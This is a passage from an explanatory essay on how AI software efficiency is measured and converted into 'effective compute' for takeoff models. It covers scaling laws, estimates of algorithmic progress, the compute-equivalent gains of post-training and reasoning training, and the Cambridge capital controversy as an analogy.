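Effective compute can still be a good approximation if the multiplier changes slowly over the range a model covers. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who compared their modern Transformer with one that used the components of an early Transformer and found exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. These imply that the multiplier grows roughly as C^0.045, or by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Over two or three orders of magnitude, this error is small compared with the other uncertainties in a takeoff model. On this evidence, the multiplier A is nearly constant as long as everyone is improving Transformers, but the approximation fails when one type of network replaces another.

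A similar assumption appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. Its estimate of software progress treats capability as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log C + b

If software raises b, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor at every scale, so effective compute is well defined. If software raises the slope k, the gain grows with compute. The estimate assumes that software progress only raises b. Testing this assumption would require evidence of how much software raises capability at several fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which the paper leaves to later work.

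Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in calibrating their feedback loop. In Epoch's data, 1% more training compute goes with about 6.5% more capability, if capability is the exponential of the index. They assume that 1% more software efficiency has the same effect, and conclude that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. This substitution is exact if performance depends only on the product C × A. They acknowledge that if progress favours large scales, the 6.5 measures only the effect of compute. If software had half the effect of compute, the threshold would be about 31%. They also argue that capability has looked close to linear in the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. This supports using a constant slope for compute, but it doesn't show that software has the same slope.

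These estimates mostly concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Forethought suspects that techniques applied after pretraining also depend strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence for this.

### Units in a new paradigm

The approximation is least useful when AI researchers find a new paradigm, a way of building AI that scales quite differently from current methods. Suppose that in the new paradigm one doubling of compute raises capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so each doubling in the new paradigm equals about ten of today's. If software then makes the new paradigm ten times as efficient, effective compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude in today's units and by one in the new paradigm's.

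Old methods may also reach a plateau. If no amount of compute would let them match the new ones, effective compute in the old units is infinite or undefined. Hernandez and Brown discuss a milder version of this problem. They guess that enlarging DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, until it played Go as well as the 2016 program AlphaGo could easily have taken at least a thousand times as much compute. They argue that if the older method is brute-force search, the ratio becomes astronomical and may mean little, and they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead. Measurements like their factor of 44 therefore leave out much of the progress that first made a result possible.

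The choice of unit can also reverse a takeoff model's forecast, as squaring A did with Jones's equation. If each doubling of cumulative research yields half a doubling of efficiency in the new units, it yields five doublings in the old ones. A model that assumes research labour doubles whenever A doubles would forecast a slowdown in the new units (r = 0.5) and an explosion in the old ones (r = 5).

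## Pretraining loss and other yardsticks behind efficiency estimates

Effective compute also depends on the yardstick, and for language models the usual one is *pretraining loss*. During pretraining, a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on that prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, ½ gives 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. Researchers also report its exponential, the perplexity. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, which a model would score if it always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct.

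### The scaling law and its floor

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. With the fitted values that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists, the formula is

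L(N, D) = L_min + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to the limited amount of text. L_min is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even for an unlimited model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. (Hoffmann and colleagues write it as E, the letter that elsewhere stands for effective compute.)

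Training takes about 6·N·D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the solution in closed form. With the values above, the best N grows as C^0.45 and the best D as C^0.55. Putting these back into the formula shows that the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154), so it roughly halves with each hundredfold increase in compute:

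| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.91 |
| 10^22 | 0.45 |
| 10^24 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 | 0.11 |
| 10^28 | 0.05 |

Training the largest model on the largest text in the experiments would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the last three rows are extrapolations.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this formula to estimate how fast training methods had improved. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. For 231 models, released between 2012 and 2023, they had all the data the formula needs, namely the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the loss on at least one of three standard test texts. Two of those texts, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, come from Wikipedia, and the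 third, Penn Treebank, consists of newspaper articles.

Because few of these models have the same loss, Ho and colleagues fit all of them at once instead of comparing them in pairs. They assumed that better methods increase the effective number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, by constant percentages every year. In the formula, N becomes N·e^(g_N·t) and D becomes D·e^(g_D·t), where t is the time since a reference year. They then found the growth rates g_N and g_D that best fit the models. Since compute is proportional to N·D, software efficiency grows at the rate g_N + g_D.

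"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates in its preferred fit that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). The paper tries about 90 versions of its formula and ranks them by how well each predicts models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together give a halving time of 7.8 months. The data can't show whether methods became better at using parameters or at using text, because when the estimate of one rate goes up, the other goes down. Neither rate differs significantly from zero on its own, and only their sum is well determined.

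The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain comes from this estimate. Ho and colleagues were themselves cautious about that figure, because they had extended the yearly rate over about nine years and their data contained no gain that large.

Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which was to choose a known model and track how much compute later models needed to match its loss. The halving time was 14.9 months when the target was Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, and 5.9 months when it was GPT-2. The same kind of test on the same kind of text therefore gave a yearly gain of 1.7-fold or 4.1-fold, depending on the target. This was part of the reason they preferred the fitted formula. But the formula has a single rate only because they assumed that progress is equally fast at every loss level. Gundlach and colleagues found that this assumption of a constant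 multiplier fails when one type of network replaces another.

### Loss as a measure of capability

Ho and colleagues held constant the average error in predicting Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. This error may not be a good proxy for what an AI system can do.

Loss has two advantages over benchmarks. It falls smoothly with compute, so it reflects small improvements, whereas a benchmark can't distinguish between models that all fail it or all pass it. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a list of tasks. Predicting the next token in a proof or a computer program takes some knowledge of proofs and programs, so a model with a lower loss on varied text will usually know more. In the three model families that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses to measure the effect of compute, combined benchmark scores rise with training compute. Since loss falls with compute, loss and benchmarks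 should rank models that share a training recipe in much the same order.

Loss and other yardsticks agree less well when training recipes differ. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks, so Hoffmann and colleagues also checked their conclusions on such tasks. One reason is that loss is an average. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text are the results of calculations, and a model's loss on each of them is 3. Learning to calculate perfectly would lower the model's average loss by 0.03. Slightly better guesses on the other 99% of tokens, each lowering the loss by 0.03, would reduce the average by about as much. The two improved models would have about the same loss, but only one could calculate. Ho and colleagues put a year of algorithmic progress at about 10% lower perplexity, or 0.1 lower loss, so the 0.03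 gain from learning to calculate would be equal to less than four months of progress.

The difference between loss and skill is even clearer with post-training, because two systems built on the same pretrained network have the same pretraining loss even if one has since learned new skills. Ho and colleagues left post-training out of their estimate, along with prompting and search methods, but note that such techniques can greatly improve a pretrained model.

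Efficiency estimates also depend on the test. A model's loss differs between Wikipedia and program code, and so can the ranking of two models. Loss also depends on how much preceding text the model may use. Ho and colleagues roughly calculated that longer contexts may have lowered losses by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They warn that tests with long passages may make Transformers look better relative to older networks, which they did not control for.

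The floor causes a different problem. By Hoffmann's formula, a model trained with 10^28 FLOP has a loss 0.05 above the floor, so no increase in effective compute can lower its loss by more than 0.05. A reduction of that size would raise the probability the model gives to the correct token by only about 5% on average. So either capability also levels off, or ever smaller reductions in loss bring equally large gains in capability.

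Benchmark data so far suggest that equal drops in pretraining loss do not correspond to equal gains in capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a hundredfold increase in training compute adds about 0.77 to a model's combined score at any scale, roughly three quarters of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By Hoffmann's formula, the same increase lowers loss by 0.23 starting from 10^22 FLOP, but by only 0.06 starting from 10^26. If both relationships hold, a given drop in loss corresponds to about four times as much gain in capability at the larger scale. Loss could still rank models correctly in that case.

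Existing data make it hard to tell how near the floor is. Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero in their preferred fit because their data could not determine it, and they found in a check that this made little difference to the halving time. About 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which curves with and without a floor look much alike.

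### Benchmarks, time horizons and prices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gathered 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each model has one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score follows an S-shaped curve upward as its capability rises relative to the difficulty. The researchers fitted the numbers that best reproduce all the scores, which lets them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

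The researchers acknowledge that one number can't capture what AI models can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. The number predicts benchmark scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tend to beat their predictions on a test of fixing real software and fall short on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image test. The weighting is also partly accidental, since a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count twice.

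To separate software from compute, the researchers first estimated how much compute alone raises the score, using four models from each of three generations of Meta's Llama series. On average, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 to the score. At the frontier, software adds about 0.30 a year, the same as multiplying compute by e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6. So their central estimate is a 6-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range from 1 to 50.

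Most of that range comes from the Llama step. The estimated gain is 4-fold if compute has the effect it had among the Llama 2 models, and 20-fold if it has the effect it had among the Llama 3.1 models. The second figure is higher because compute raised scores less in that generation, and the method attributes the rest of the observed progress to software. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 figure less but found no good reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best software at each date instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

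METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete yardstick called the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Tadepalli, the current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The tasks are scored automatically, and they have a clearer scope and need less outside context than real work.

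In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate progress in the whole stack, including post-training and other ways of getting more out of a finished model. They treated growth in the horizon as proportional to growth in effective compute and estimated that software contributed about 3.5-fold growth a year. Tadepalli reports a confidence interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

Some estimates are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch's Anson Ho of 10-fold a year for the whole stack. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumes 5-fold a year, which he describes as an educated guess. He avoided time horizons because he thinks they are too poorly defined to show whether they are growing faster than exponentially. Changing the assumption about that growth can move the date of fully automated coding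 in the AI Futures model from 2028 to 2049.

The last group of estimates uses the price of running a trained model. In a separate study that Tadepalli relies on, Gundlach and several co-authors estimated how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen among openly available models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a 3.2-fold efficiency gain per year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The gain depended strongly on which score they held fixed.

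Unadjusted prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen far faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Hardware and pricing decisions explain part of this. Developers also use extra training compute to make small models that are cheap to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute can save about one order of magnitude of inference compute. Prices can therefore fall because developers used more training compute, even if their methods did not improve.

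### The rates side by side

| What researchers held fixed | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text (Ho and colleagues) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| GPT-2's pretraining loss (Cunningham and colleagues) | Pretraining, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | none given |
| Combined score on 38 benchmarks (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | All software gains in the scores | 6× | 1–50× |
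| METR's time horizon (Whitfill and colleagues) | Whole stack | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Epoch's 2026 estimate | Whole stack | 10× | none given |
| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, after hardware | Running openly available models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |

The second row converts the 700-fold fall since GPT-2 into a yearly rate.

Over five years, an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year compounds to about 140-fold, while a gain of 10-fold a year compounds to 100,000-fold.

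The spread in efficiency estimates may suggest that capability isn't a single quantity. If two yardsticks rank every possible training run in the same order, any two runs that match on one also match on the other, so both yardsticks give the same software efficiency, even if they space the runs differently. If two yardsticks actually give different efficiencies for the same methods, they must therefore rank some runs differently.

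The table can't establish that much, because the estimates differ in other ways too. They cover different years, and some leave out everything after pretraining, where much recent progress may have occurred. They are also so uncertain that every range given includes a gain of 4-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that two of the yardsticks rank models similarly, since its capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The gap between 6-fold and 3.5-fold may therefore come mostly from how the two studies separated software from compute. Better evidence that the yardstick matters comes from cases where researchers changed only the target, as when Ho and colleagues got 1.7-fold with one reference model and 4.1-fold with another.

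A takeoff model's conclusion can depend on how fast it assumes software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues calculated their threshold of 15% more research effort per point on Epoch's index by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They estimate that a point has been worth about 9%, based on engineers' reports of a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points, a figure they think is too high. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to just over 9%. At 10-fold it falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds.

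Because these estimates hold performance fixed, they don't need a unit of capability. They still need a rule for deciding when two systems are at the same level, and that rule is a capability scalar, even if nobody calls it one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states this assumption openly. The assumption is easier to miss when the yardstick is loss. Cunningham and colleagues present the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 as a measure of efficiency at a fixed level of capability, but only the pretraining loss is fixed. They add that a fuller account would include what models can do with their training.

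The scalar also has to measure the capabilities that drive the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues separate the capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output, and only the first kind feeds back into AI research. Of the yardsticks in the table, METR's time horizon probably comes closest to measuring the first kind, since many of its tasks involve software and machine learning. Loss on Wikipedia articles is a much poorer measure of it, but fixed-loss estimates have the longest record and use the most direct measurements of compute.

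## Converting scaffolding, tools and reasoning training into compute

Developers can improve a model a great deal after pretraining, and the techniques they use are called *post-training enhancements*. The main kinds are:

- Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as worked solutions to maths problems.
- Prompting, which changes the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).
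- Tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and act in steps by splitting up a task, storing notes and feeding the result of each action back to the model.
- Selection, in which the model produces many answers and a rule or a second model picks one.
- Reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely.

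Scaffolding, tools and reasoning training could speed up a software feedback loop because they don't need a new pretraining run. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that repeatedly improving one model after pretraining may avoid that delay. But post-training gains are measured in benchmark points, while takeoff models require a multiplier on compute.

### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

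Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a conversion. (The first author is the Tom Davidson of the takeoff model.) The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement it brings. To calculate it, a researcher would:

1. Measure the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C.
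2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same compute C and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute a model without the technique would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 requires a curve of score against compute. If the score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the technique adds g points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

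Suppose a technique adds 4 points on a benchmark where scores rise 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 10^(4/5), or about 6.3. If the same technique adds 2 points on a second benchmark, where scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase, its gain there is 10^(2/10), or about 1.6.

The compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on both the technique and the benchmark. A forecaster who applied the first benchmark's multiplier of 6.3 to the second would predict an 8-point gain there, when the actual gain is 2 points. No amount of extra compute would give a plain model the improved model's scores on both benchmarks, because matching it takes 6.3 times the compute on the first and 1.6 times on the second.

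### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They mostly looked for a small model that used a technique and beat a larger model that did not. The ratio of the two models' training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20.

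Some of their estimates are:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on some benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
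| Scaffolding (the LATS agent) | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Selection from 100 answers by a second model | More than 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on general science; more than 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 for following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

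Most of the gains they calculated were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pretraining, although several techniques made the model much more expensive to run.

These figures describe the techniques of 2020 to 2023, and many are probably too high. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does best. InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from human raters' preferences, which are almost exactly what its training optimised. The gain of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training text for its size. Scaling up PaLM therefore improved results less than it should have, which made prompting look better in comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that were probably better trained, they found gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks.

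### Reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained extensively to reason in long chains of steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates its compute-equivalent gain by fitting an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute to earlier GPT models. The gain is the pretraining compute needed to reach o1's score, according to the curve, divided by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

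Part of this gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. Reasoning training and extended thinking time contributed roughly equally, so a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each. With extended thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. A forecaster who enters the full tenfold gain in a takeoff model should therefore also increase the compute needed to run each AI researcher.

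The gain also varied by benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on a maths competition test as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training helps most when answers are easy to check. Most benchmark tasks are easy to check, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

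Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Where a model's score fell, the training had a compute-equivalent gain below 1.

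Their results also depended on how many attempts they allowed the models. After training, the models often solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. The technique therefore counts as a gain in effective compute when measured on a single attempt, but as a loss when measured within 1,024. On BoxNet, a reasoning task the Qwen model had rarely solved, both measures improved, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

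### How far reasoning training scales

Early reasoning training used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) forecasts that reasoning compute will grow tenfold every few months, as it did between o1 and its successor o3, until it catches up with total training compute after perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to match that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

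When reinforcement learning used only a few per cent of training compute, nearly all of its gain came from a better method. Once developers use as much compute for it as for pretraining, much of any further gain comes from more compute. An estimate that includes only pretraining compute would count the whole gain as software progress. The part that came from more compute would not continue in a feedback loop with fixed compute.

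Returns to reinforcement learning also diminish. "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fits performance to an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, and finds that the ceiling depends on the training method. A curve fitted to the early part of a run correctly predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, but the test problems were like those in training. Cheng and colleagues found that such predictions were less reliable for some mixes of training data and some subjects.

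Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking time takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord argues that developers could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

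Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it did after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly constant number of points, and models pretrained on more games gained more points per tenfold increase. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

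In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose as the total budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, this share rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always takes the largest share. Shen and colleagues used at most about 10^20 FLOP for pretraining, so their experiments may not have reached the point where the share begins to fall.

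### Gains that no amount of pretraining would match

Some techniques let a model do things it could not otherwise do at all. A language model without scaffolding cannot run a program, save a file or look up today's news, however much text its developers trained it on. On a task that requires one of these, C′ does not exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many kinds of scaffolding.

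The conversion also breaks down when pretraining barely helps. As s approaches zero, 10^(g/s) grows without limit, so a huge gain may only mean that the benchmark responds poorly to compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that cleaned training text and majority voting (submitting the model's most common answer) were together equivalent to 1,200,000 times as much compute on a test of competition maths, but only 6 times as much on a test of school maths problems. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. On a test of algebra questions, a larger model scored lower than a smaller one, so the formula gave a meaningless gain of 0.05 for chain-of-thought prompting, even though the technique raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

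Even where the curve isn't close to flat, C′ may be purely hypothetical. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025. Synthetic text might fill the gap, but it would probably change how performance scales.

This is a serious problem for takeoff models, because AI research consists largely of running experiments and fixing code over many steps. Researchers could instead put models of different sizes into the same scaffold and measure how the score rises with compute. They could then express the gain from a better scaffold as a multiple of compute, but not the gain from adding the first scaffold. Davidson and colleagues recommend comparing scaffolds in this way, but had little data for it.

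### Gains that change with model size

Many post-training gains grow with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger models learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning on maths. In that study, however, a 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one because the same compute allowed the smaller model more training steps.

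A small change in points can make a large difference to the multiplier. If a benchmark score rises 5 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and reinforcement learning adds 4 points at one scale and 5 points at ten times that scale, then the multiplier from reinforcement learning rises from 6.3 to 10.

Other gains shrink near the frontier. Microsoft's Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed answers from larger models, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The same method can't improve the largest existing model, because it needs a better model to learn from. This limit matters for a feedback loop, which has to improve the most capable models.

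When a gain depends on scale, its definition becomes ambiguous. It could be the extra compute a plain model would need to match the improved one, or the compute the technique saves at the plain model's level of performance. In the earlier example, the old method's error falls as C^(−0.10) and the new method's as C^(−0.12). The old method would need 10^12 units of compute to match the new one at 10^10, so the gain is 100-fold by the first definition. The new method needs only about 10^8.3 units to match the old one at 10^10, so the gain is about 46-fold by the second. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition and calculate each gain at the scale of the original experiment, without extrapolating.

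### Overlapping gains

Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains of several techniques assumes that each one adds the same number of points whether or not the others are present. Suppose a calculator prevents mistakes worth 4 points on a benchmark where scores rise 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute. Majority voting also prevents mistakes worth 4 points, but the calculator would have prevented 3 points' worth of those anyway. Each technique alone is equivalent to 6.3 times as much compute, and multiplying the two gains gives about 40. Together they add 5 points, which is equivalent to 10 times as much compute.

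Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gain from combining techniques falls well below the product of the separate gains, but they found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together. One example that fits is AlphaCode, a program-writing system. Five changes raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.4%, but a sixth, which grouped similar candidate answers before choosing among them, left the share at 12.2%. Gundlach and colleagues tested how several pretraining improvements interacted and reduced the combined multiplier accordingly.

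Techniques can also strengthen each other, so multiplying their separate gains can underestimate the combined gain. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. If so, extra thinking time helps little without the training, and the training helps less without the extra time.

### Why forecasters convert anyway

The best argument for using the compute-equivalent gain is that a takeoff model that leaves out post-training implicitly sets this gain to 1, as if post-training added nothing. Chan and colleagues say that most estimates of r, the returns to research, neglect improvements outside pretraining, such as better post-training and scaffolding, and that the true r could therefore be higher.

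Estimates of pretraining efficiency could leave out a large part of software progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, or about 1.4 doublings. If reasoning training added a further tenfold gain over two years, or about 1.7 doublings a year, total progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. If the estimate of research effort stayed the same, an r of 0.8 would become 1.7, and a forecast of slowing progress would become one of accelerating progress.

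But this calculation shows the direction of the error more reliably than its size. With Epoch AI's range of 1-fold to 100-fold, r could be between 0.8 and 2.7. Research effort should also include the people who work on post-training, and r rises by less if their number has grown quickly. The tenfold gain may also be partly a one-off, since developers started with almost no reasoning training.

Regulators face a similar problem when they set rules by training compute, because later techniques can make a model more capable without a new training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests they could allow for this with a safety buffer, expressed as equivalent pretraining compute. According to the paper, such techniques are unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. However, a 100-fold gain, the top of Epoch AI's range, would do that on some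 benchmarks.

A very rough conversion is enough for a safety buffer, because a regulator worried mainly about dangerous models can choose a figure from the high end of the range. A takeoff model needs a central estimate, because an error in either direction can change whether r is above 1.

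## Combining unlike software improvements into one number

Software efficiency, A, covers many unlike improvements. Developers can change a network's architecture, its optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters after each training step), its kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the chips) or the handling of training data. They can also make the finished model run faster or teach it new skills. Each improvement has its own natural measure, such as training steps saved, the share of a chip's capacity in use or the number of tasks solved, so they are hard to combine into one number. Economists had the same problem with K, the capital in Solow's formula, and argued about it from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s.

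### Looms, lorries and the rate of interest

An economy's capital includes looms and lorries, and no physical unit usefully measures both, so economists add up their values. In a 1953 article, Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge, England, complained that students learn to write output as a function of labour and capital without asking what units the capital is in. Cohen and Harcourt (2003), in *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*, date the public controversy from her article.

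Her complaint is serious because the value of a machine depends on the rate of interest. Suppose a loom takes 10 hours of labour, done one year before it is ready, and a lorry takes 10 hours, done four years before. If interest is zero, each is worth 10 hours of wages. At 20% a year, the loom is worth 10 × 1.2 = 12 and the lorry 10 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 20.7, because interest builds up for longer on the money spent on the lorry. A country with four looms therefore has more capital than a country with three lorries at zero interest (40 against 30) but less at 20% (48 against 62), even though neither has built or scrapped a machine. Valuing machines by their future output has the same problem, because converting future output to its value today also requires a rate of interest.

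Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist also at Cambridge, argued that this made the theory of the time circular. Economists used the quantity of capital to explain the rate of interest. Where capital is plentiful, they reasoned, an extra unit adds little, so interest is low. But the quantity of capital cannot explain the rate of interest if measuring that quantity requires already knowing the rate.

*Reswitching* shows that a lower interest rate need not lead firms to more capital-intensive methods. Defenders of K at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the other Cambridge, had still been able to hope that it always would. Cohen and Harcourt retell an example by Paul Samuelson, the leading figure on the American side, with two ways of making a bottle of champagne. The brandy method takes 7 units of labour two periods before the sale. The grape juice method takes 2 units three periods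 before and 6 units one period before. With interest rate r per period, the costs in units of wages are 7(1+r)² for the brandy method and 2(1+r)³ + 6(1+r) for the grape juice method.

| Interest rate per period | Brandy method | Grape juice method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 | Brandy |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 | Grape juice |
| 150% | 43.8 | 46.3 | Brandy |

The two methods cost the same at interest rates of 50% and 100% per period, or about 4% and 7% a year if a period lasts ten years. The grape juice method is cheaper between those rates, and the brandy method is cheaper at lower and higher ones, so we cannot tell from a producer's choice which method uses more capital. When the rate falls just below 100%, producers even switch to the grape juice method, which uses less capital per worker.

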